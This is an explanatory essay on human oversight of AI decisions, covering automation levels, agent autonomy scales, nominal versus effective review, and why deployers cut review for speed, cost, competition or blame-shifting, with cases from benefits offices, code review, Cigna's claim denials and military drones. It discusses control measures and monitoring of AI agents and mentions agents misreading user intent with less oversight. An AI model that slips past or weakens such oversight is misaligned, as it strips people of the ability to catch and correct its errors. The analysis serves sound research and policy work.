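# Human oversight in AI decision hierarchies and the risk of catastrophe

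## Where people stand in an AI decision hierarchy

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the role people keep in decisions that AI systems help make or carry out. For example, a radiologist checks the regions that an image-reading program marked on a brain scan, a police officer reads a risk score before deciding whether to charge a suspect, and a programmer monitors a coding system's log while it edits files. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

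A decision hierarchy is the chain of steps, people and systems through which an organisation gathers information, recommends, approves and acts. The organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it) decides how much of the chain people still handle. Decision-support systems only rank, recommend or summarise, and leave the formal decision to a person. Other systems take actions themselves. Whether reducing the human role makes catastrophe more likely depends first on what people did in that role, and the usual labels are a poor guide to that.

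### Four steps of one decision

Suppose a benefits office suspects that a claimant has not declared all her income. A person or a program first gathers her bank and tax records. The next step is analysis, which involves comparing the records with the claim and estimating how likely the claim is to be false. The office then chooses whether to leave the payment alone, ask for documents or stop the money. Finally, it acts on that choice.

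Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automated work into these four steps and proposed that designers set the degree of automation separately for each. The benefits office might let software collect every record and compute every score, leave the choice to a caseworker, and let software stop the payment once she has signed. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who used to read bank statements and now reads a score has a different job, even if she has the same title and still signs the decisions.

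Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had already set out a ten-level scale for the degree of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. The scale later spread far beyond that setting. In the wording that later writers usually reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers the full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

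The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters because it determines what happens when the caseworker doesn't respond. If the caseworker is ill or has four hundred files waiting, a level 5 system stops no payments, while a level 6 system stops them all.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of AI uses three coarser terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody approves the action or watches in time to intervene. Someone who reads the log the next morning was therefore out of the loop for everything that happened overnight.

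The benefits office has a human in the loop, since no payment stops without the caseworker's approval. But she sees only a name, a score of 0.93 and a recommendation to stop the money. If the matching software has attached another woman's bank account to the claimant's file, she can't tell from the screen. The software also selected which files reached her, so a mistake in a file it passed over will never come to her for approval. She controls the final step but depends wholly on the two before it. If she had the underlying records, half an hour per file and a supervisor who did not mind refusals, she would be in a completely different position to judge the recommendation, but the arrangement would still be called "human in the loop".

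Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace this blind spot to a model that writers on autonomy borrowed from the military strategist John Boyd, in which a decision-maker observes, orients, decides and acts. Scales of autonomy concentrate on deciding and acting, but Boyd put almost all the complexity into orienting, or making sense of what one has observed. The familiar failures of human supervisors (losing track of the situation, missing a change of context) mostly happen at that stage. The label also depends on where somebody draws the system's boundary. An automated production line with a human inspector at the end can count as a machine under outside oversight or as one larger system with a human in the loop, even though the inspector rejects the same products either way.

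In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending and left decisions about custody or rehabilitation to officers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. It treats this as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, and proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, deployers should presume that the system is deciding. This is a sensible precaution, but the Durham evidence for it is thin. Officers and the tool may often have agreed because both were right, and the briefing doesn't give the figure needed to check this, which is how often officers overruled the tool when it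 was wrong.

### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. One request to an agent can lead to hundreds of small decisions, so there is no longer a clear answer to who approves "the" decision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs the agent to operate without its user. To show that the levels do not depend on how capable the agent is, they give an example in which only the user's role changes, while the model, its tools and the request stay the same. The user in the example wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

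| User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code | Everything; the agent takes no action without the user's consent |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
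| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user about sources and priorities | Comment, pause and request changes, possibly without any means of taking over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential step | Approve or refuse what the agent submits |
| 5. Observer | The agent goes from request to finished report | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

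The difference between a consultant and an approver is subtle, but it shows how authority can shift to an agent while a person stays involved. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent may ask the user, as consultant, what they want from it. A level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user, as approver, to confirm. The user responds in both cases, but only the first question leaves the options open.

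An approver is also in the loop for only some actions, and the agent itself selects which ones. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that disengaged users will approve anything. They add that the risk may be about the same with an approver who always clicks yes as with an observer. Their example is an agent that can earn money after "a simple approval", which they consider about as risky as one that earns money on its own.

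Other researchers have begun to use the scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies it to agents that organisations build for themselves and pairs higher levels with stricter governance. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required level 2 for inclusion in their survey of 30 widely used agents. They worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, so outsiders will often be unable to find out what checks surround a given agent.

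Within a single product, people move along the scale as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the time users reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a move from in the loop to on the loop.

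That interpretation is plausible, and the rising interruptions count against the idea that experienced users had stopped monitoring, but they do not measure how many errors those users missed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), but another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Oversight and control

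A person can also influence a decision without taking part in it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards often treat as one. Control prevents failures through operational measures before or during use, such as a limit written into the software, a sealed test environment, or a person whose approval the system needs. Oversight works after the event or at the level of policy. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one, through means such as audits, appeals, accident reports and liability. The two overlap when someone monitors a running system and intervenes, but the monitoring prevents harm only because a control, such as a stop button, is available.

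In the benefits office, a rule that no payment to a family with children may stop before a home visit is a control, while a quarterly audit of wrongly stopped payments is oversight. After an audit, the office can restore the money, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed in the meantime. Manheim and Homewood likewise argue that the value of retrospective review depends on how reversible the harm is, giving the example of banks, which can often reverse a fraudulent transfer. If the harm is irreversible, an audit can at most help prevent it from happening again.

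People generally use "human oversight" more loosely, to cover both monitoring and intervention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include both in one definition and spread them over several layers of an organisation. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches many cases for a gradual decline in accuracy and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order that retraining. A hospital could therefore stop checking every report and still have people in the hierarchy, but they would catch different errors and catch them later.

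### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it. The caseworker who sees only a score lacks information. The EDPS gives an example of people who lacked authority. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so more time or better training for its members would not have helped.

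Oversight is effective when a person can detect a wrong output and prevent its consequences, and does so at a measurable rate. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must notice a bad output that the system presents as a good one. In synergy, the person corrects the errors and leaves correct outputs alone, and the pair outperforms either working separately.

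Human involvement can make results worse. Gaube and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes introduce inaccuracies and biases, and Feng and colleagues allow that an agent may do better alone when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Nominal oversight also creates an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Managers may then skip other safeguards because they believe somebody is checking. Manheim and Homewood therefore put the burden of proof on developers and deployers, and argue that announcing a human in the loop demonstrates nothing until they explain which risks the person addresses and how that person would notice a failure. There is no agreement on what people need to exercise meaningful human control, that is, control in substance.

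### From less oversight to catastrophe

Most failures of oversight do no more harm than a wrongly stopped benefit, which can ruin a household. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of people's ability to direct their institutions. That loss could build up without a single dramatic event, through many delegations that were each reasonable at the time but that nobody can later reverse.

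The argument that weaker oversight can lead to catastrophe starts with incentives. Speed, cost, competition and the wish to avoid blame lead deployers to reduce the human role in decisions or keep it in name only. Less effective review lowers the catch rate, which is the share of harmful errors that review stops before they take effect, so more errors get through, and some of them are catastrophic. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) concedes the middle of this argument in general terms, saying that agents have more room to misread what users intend because they act with less human oversight. The admission carries some weight because Anthropic sells agents, but it only describes a mechanism and includes no measurements.

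The argument can fail at each point. Deployers may mainly cut reviews that were already nominal, which would barely change the catch rate, and removing reviewers who were adding errors would be an improvement. Or the errors that get through may be small and easy to repair. Anthropic's figures on agents offer some support for this last possibility. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. However, the company's own model classified each action without the surrounding context, and the 73% includes nominal approval as well as effective review. The 0.8% also amounts to roughly 8,000 actions, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

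Other safeguards, human and technical, usually stand between an irreversible action, such as sending an email, and mass death. How much protection they add once a reviewer has been removed depends on whether they fail independently. If the alarm, the backup check and the senior official all rely on the same data or model, one mistake can make all three fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

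## Speed, volume, cost and competition as reasons to cut human review

The number of reviewers an organisation needs equals the number of decisions to be checked each day times the minutes per review, divided by the minutes each reviewer has for reviews each day. If a benefits office flags 120 claims a day, checking the records properly takes 30 minutes per claim, and a caseworker has six hours a day for this after meetings and phone calls, the office needs 120 × 30 ÷ 360 = 10 caseworkers.

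The office then buys software that checks every claim against the claimant's bank records overnight, and the number of flags rises to 1,200 a day. Reviewing them all in full would now take 100 caseworkers. The office has four options, which it can combine.

| Way out | What the office does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | Employs 90 more caseworkers | Every file still gets half an hour, and the wage bill grows tenfold |
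| Slow down | Keeps deciding 120 files a day | Another 1,080 files join the queue every day |
| Review less of each | Gives each file three minutes | Ten caseworkers approve all 1,200 |
| Review fewer | Gives 120 files half an hour | The other 1,080 go through with nobody looking |

Hiring and slowing down preserve the quality of review but give up most of the benefits the office bought the software to get. The other two options add nothing to the budget. Shorter reviews are also hard for outsiders to notice, because a caseworker still approves every file.

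Reviewing fewer files in full can be better than skimming them all. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 flags are wrong, and caseworkers spot 80% of errors in half an hour but only 10% in three minutes. Skimming every file stops 6 errors, and full reviews of 120 files picked at random stop about 5. But if the office can pick out 120 files that contain half of the errors (perhaps those of claimants with common surnames), full reviews stop 24. So the damage from cutting review depends a lot on whether anyone knows where the errors are likely to be.

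### One software company's doubled output

Software companies keep unusually good records of human review. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After removing shifts that affected all developers in the same month, the researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI, a factor of 1.46 on their main estimate, but reviewers had to handle the full increase.

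The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests people reviewed or commented on for every 100 the company used to handle.

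| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 210 |
| Commented on by a person | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 100 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The company handled the extra code in four ways at once. More developers took on reviews. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to a merge. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Many changes skipped human review, as automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

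It is less clear that any of this did harm. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain. One explanation is that much of the lost review had been nominal. Even before the mandate, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and still leave no comment. Another is that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. We can infer little about catastrophe from either explanation, because a single severe security hole would barely change the rate of reversals and might stay hidden for years.

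The company measured success by merged pull requests, so its managers could see the speed-up in their main figure but not the change in review. It also put no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller increases. But reviewers elsewhere are under pressure too. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a higher volume of pull requests as AI-authored ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Such developers are the most likely to complain, so the interviews show how review gets thinner but not how often. The paper also cites the extreme case of the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of the code.

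### When a review costs more than it saves

A deployer that could afford more reviewers may still decide that they are not worth the money. On average, a review saves the deployer the chance of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times what the error would cost the deployer. Say that half an hour of a caseworker's time costs the benefits office $20, that 10% of flags are wrong, that she catches 80% of those, and that each wrongly stopped payment costs the office $500 in complaints and corrections. The review saves $40, so it is worth doing. If better software reduces the error rate to 2%, the same review saves only $8, and the office has a reason to drop it. A claimant can still lose her home over a wrong flag, but the office leaves that loss out of its calculation because it doesn't pay for the home.

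AI also makes human review the expensive part of the process. At the company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. Half an hour of a software engineer's time usually costs more than that.

The American health insurer Cigna made this kind of calculation long before the current generation of AI. In many states, a company doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated the company with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests without reviewing the claims. The review requirement had therefore protected patients however good or bad the reviewers were, because rejecting a small claim cost more than paying it.

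Cigna's PXDX system removed the expense of full review. Cigna listed which procedures it accepted for which diagnoses, software flagged the claims that did not match, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 in ten seconds. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system, and estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Each denial would have saved roughly $135, less than the few hundred dollars a full review would have cost.

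Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 150 doctors full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and that "it's not efficient".

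Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* described PXDX as a simple tool to speed up payments to physicians. Muney said the list targeted care that patients did not need. Some of the denials were surely correct, but nobody outside the company knows how many. Appeals are a poor guide to that number, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One who did, a doctor with a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, lost his first appeal and won only when an outside reviewer read his records seven months after the test.

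The practice was then challenged in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, whose *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerned health plans that promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PXDX satisfied that promise. The judge held that the plans could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage, however, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. He also dismissed every claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, and found no evidence that PXDX had processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm"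 at all. By August 2026, no court had decided what the doctors actually did. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action were due to run from October 2026 to March 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Decisions faster than any reviewer

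Hiring more reviewers allows more decisions to be reviewed, but it doesn't make each review faster. Ten caseworkers can read ten files at once, but each file still takes half an hour. If a decision must be made within a second, people cannot review it first, however much is spent. They can only set the rules beforehand and monitor the system.

Discussions of military AI often treat speed and volume as one problem. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) divides a day by the thousand strikes reported in the war between the United States and Iran to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. But that is the interval between strikes, and ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each decision. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 targets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher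 Brief. At ten minutes per target, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about 50 analysts working 40-hour weeks. An army short of soldiers may choose not to assign 50 trained analysts to this work, but human review would still be possible.

Time is a real constraint for Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The author argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire within fractions of a second under rules set in advance.

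### Competition between deployers

Even a deployer with time and money for human review may cut it because it expects to lose ground to a rival that cuts it. In the table, two deployers, A and B, each either keep human review or cut it. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, before counting any catastrophe.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
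| **A cuts review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. A therefore gains 1 by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose cutting review also raises the chance that A's system causes a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and that the harm would come to 10,000 on the same scale. A then causes an expected harm of 10 for a gain of 1. If A would bear 5% of the harm and strangers the rest, its own expected loss is only 0.5, so it still gains by cutting review. It breaks even at 10% and loses only if its share is higher. The danger from B's system doesn't affect this calculation, because A faces it either way. The possibility of bankruptcy further weakens A's incentive to keep review,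 since a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it harms.

The deployer must also estimate its own loss correctly in advance. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with earlier industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk, and that staff come to see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects. In their example, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX under business pressure. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for more than a year. Boeing bore a large share of that harm, but the prospect of bearing it had not stopped the company from suppressing the work.

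In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present a related model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much caution to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. A disaster would harm the winner along with everyone else, but teams may still take risks because losing the race is also bad for them. The more they dislike a rival winning, the more risk they accept. Adding teams generally increases the danger, as does giving teams more information about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry.

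Their model covers a single race between developers, whereas deployers compete month after month. Repeated competition can help preserve review, because a deployer that cuts review today may provoke its rival into cutting tomorrow, and both might keep reviewing to avoid that. But each would have to see what the other was doing. Outsiders can rarely tell how carefully a company reviews its AI system's output, and an agreement to keep reviewing is hard to sustain if either side can break it unnoticed.

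### The table and military policy

Military planners state the competitive argument openly. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. In terms of the table, he was claiming that the gain from speed exceeds the expected harm from the errors. He was writing about the adoption of AI in general, not ordering the removal of people from targeting decisions.

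The British debate comes closer to such an order. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. One British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This resembles the reasoning in the table, where cutting review has a payoff 1 higher whether the opponent cuts review or keeps it. A government that reasons this way would want to drop the requirement even if Russia kept one. If the official instead meant that Britain would keep human choice as long as its opponents did, then the payoffs differ from those in the table, and a verifiable agreement could change the British decision.

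A deployer's decision to cut human review also depends on how much of the resulting harm it bears. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry that doesn't count the civilians it kills by mistake will also leave them out when it weighs the harms of faster targeting.

Ukraine's drones fit the table less well. Russian jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its operator, so the drone may have no way to get approval. A drone that must wait for a signal is then useless, and the gain from letting it continue is much larger than a small edge over a rival. Drones differ in what they do after losing the link. With terminal guidance, a person has already picked the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, so the operator loses the chance to call off the attack. Semafor reports that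 drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets under jamming. The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare, with most systems using autonomy for guidance, for navigation through jamming or to avoid collisions. Both accounts may be right if the capability is spreading faster than its use, but neither counts the attacks in which the drone chose the target.

### The case for speed, and the case against

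Delay also harms people. The Cipher Brief cites a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, and frontline units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. An army in that position can reasonably argue that anyone it keeps near the front to approve decisions may die there, and that its review standards will protect nobody if it loses the war. The strength of this argument depends on what the person is doing there. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators off the battlefield. His eventual aim is full autonomy, which would take them out of the loop, but his near-term plan is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect them and keep them in the loop as long as the link holds.

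Errors in defence and attack also have different consequences. An interceptor that fires at the wrong object over open country has probably wasted a cheap drone, though the error could be far worse near an airport, whereas an analyst who approves a wrong entry on a list of ground targets may kill a family. The case for removing human approval is therefore strong for interceptors, where a person is too slow to help, and much weaker for a target list that might wait ten minutes.

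The article in War on the Rocks accepts that Western militaries need to match their opponents' capabilities and cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed AI allows, but it argues that good oversight is a strategic advantage. A lawful strike can still wreck secret ceasefire talks, split a coalition or turn a local population against the army that carried it out, and the author holds that only a person can weigh these consequences and answer for the result. AI could help that person by raising precedents and allies' concerns, or by attacking each recommendation as an opponent would. In terms of the capacity formula, the reviewer would catch more in the same time. But the author concedes that questioning a system's reasoning can use up the time the system saved, and that software that ranks the options also determines which ones a commander sees.

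If this is right, the table's numbers are wrong. If only one side cuts review, it would get less than 3, because the loss of allies and public support would outweigh the 1 it gained. The claim is plausible for errors that become public quickly, such as a strike on a wedding that appears on television the same night. But the article offers no measurements. The benefits it describes also build up over years and are shared across an alliance, while a commander who skips a review saves time immediately. Competition is least likely to reward the more careful side when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened, because allies and voters have no record of errors to judge by.

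## Avoiding accountability by removing the human or keeping one to blame

A deployer that is held accountable for its errors has a reason to pay for human review. That reason weakens if the deployer can shift the blame, which it can do in two opposite ways. A benefits office, for example, can remove the caseworker and tell a claimant who has lost her payments that the system made the decision. Or it can keep the caseworker, allow only three minutes per file, and blame the caseworker for any errors because she signed the decisions.

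### A gap, a crumple zone and a sink

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. But a learning machine changes its own rules while it runs. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. A responsibility gap exists when nobody had enough control over a machine's action to deserve the blame for it.

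Matthias considered the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He rejected this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist because, he wrote, nobody would need the machine if every such machine could have its own expert.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war crimes by autonomous weapons. He considered blaming the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. But the designers built the weapon to choose for itself, the officer could not control what it chose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be answerable for killing in war.

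Critics reply that an officer who releases a weapon she can't predict has still chosen to release it, and that people are often blamed for knowingly taking a risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The reply seems right for most deployers. The benefits office can't foresee which claimants its software will wrong, but it can measure the software's error rate, and it decides whether to use the software. A responsibility gap remains only for kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect.

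In other cases, people blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators relied on instead stayed full throughout, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

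A person is in a crumple zone when her share of the blame is larger than her share of the control, even if she made a mistake, as the operators did.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish says this was because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiries, and because the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. By this reasoning, an operator is most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and she seems to have had a chance to stop it. A caseworker with an approval button seems to have had that chance, whether or not she could have known that anything was wrong.

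In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies (2024) describes accountability sinks, arrangements that prevent the people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. For example, a passenger with a cancelled ticket argues with a desk clerk who can't rebook her, while the managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaint. Software can serve the same function as the policy. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related habit called moral outsourcing, in which companies deflect responsibility by talking about an algorithm as if it had made its own choice.

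| | Who controlled the outcome | Who takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, to a sufficient degree | Nobody deserves it |
| Moral crumple zone | Mostly designers and managers | The operator |
| Accountability sink | Whoever set the rules | Nobody the affected person can reach |

### What blame costs the institution

Suppose a decision has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, which would bring a penalty of 100 in fines, compensation and lost reputation. Careful review costs 3 and cuts the chance to 0.5%. A nominal reviewer costs 0.2 and prevents nothing, but takes 80% of the blame if harm occurs.

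| | Cost of review | Expected penalty for the institution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 3 | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Nominal review | 0.2 | 2% × 100 × 20% = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No review | 0 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2 |

Nominal review is by far the cheapest option, but it leaves the danger unchanged. The saving comes at the reviewer's expense, because she now carries an expected penalty of 1.6. If she understood this and asked for 1.6 more in pay, nominal review would cost 2.2, more than having no reviewer. The arrangement therefore works best with reviewers who don't know what they are risking or can't afford to refuse.

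Suppose courts and the public put all the blame on the institution. Nominal review then costs 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, while no review still costs 2 and careful review still costs 3.5, so the institution removes the reviewer. Careful review becomes the cheapest option only when the penalty exceeds 200, because at 200 careful review and no review both cost 4.

Raising the penalty may achieve nothing while a reviewer can absorb it. The institution expects to pay 0.4% of the penalty under nominal review and 0.5% under careful review, so nominal review stays cheaper however large the penalty is. This assumes that a careful reviewer who misses something takes none of the blame. If she also took 80%, careful review would become the cheapest option at a penalty of about 933. A regulator that wants careful review should therefore first stop the institution from passing on the blame, and then raise the penalty.

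### Experiments on shifting blame

The 80% is an invented figure, but experiments give some idea of how much blame people can shift. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. In some sessions, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

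When nobody could punish, 17% of A players passed the choice to B, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating reduced A's punishment. A lost 4.27 points on average after choosing the unfair split directly, but only 1.31 when B chose it, while B lost 3.96. In another version, A could get the unfair split only by passing the choice to B, yet A still lost just 1.53 points when B chose it. The pattern of punishment held steady as groups gained experience over ten rounds, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

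The comparison between sessions with and without punishment is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame, but weaker evidence about nominal reviewers. B chose freely and profited from the unfair split, so B deserved much of the punishment. A caseworker with three minutes per file doesn't have that freedom, and outsiders who knew this might blame her less.

Bartling and Fischbacher also let A delegate the decision to a computerised die, which everyone knew would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. After an unfair result, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose that split directly. Delegating to the die thus removed about 36% of A's punishment, while delegating to a person removed about 69%. If those reductions applied to the worked example, the deployer would lose about 1.28 with no review and about 0.81 with nominal review, so it would still lose less by keeping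 a person to blame than by blaming the machine. But a die is a poor stand-in for AI, because people may excuse a deployer that trusted a system with a good record, or judge it more harshly for having selected the system.

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attribute this to motive, since people do not suspect an algorithm of prejudice. The effect may therefore be smaller for a car crash or a wrongly stopped payment, where few people would suspect a human of malice either.

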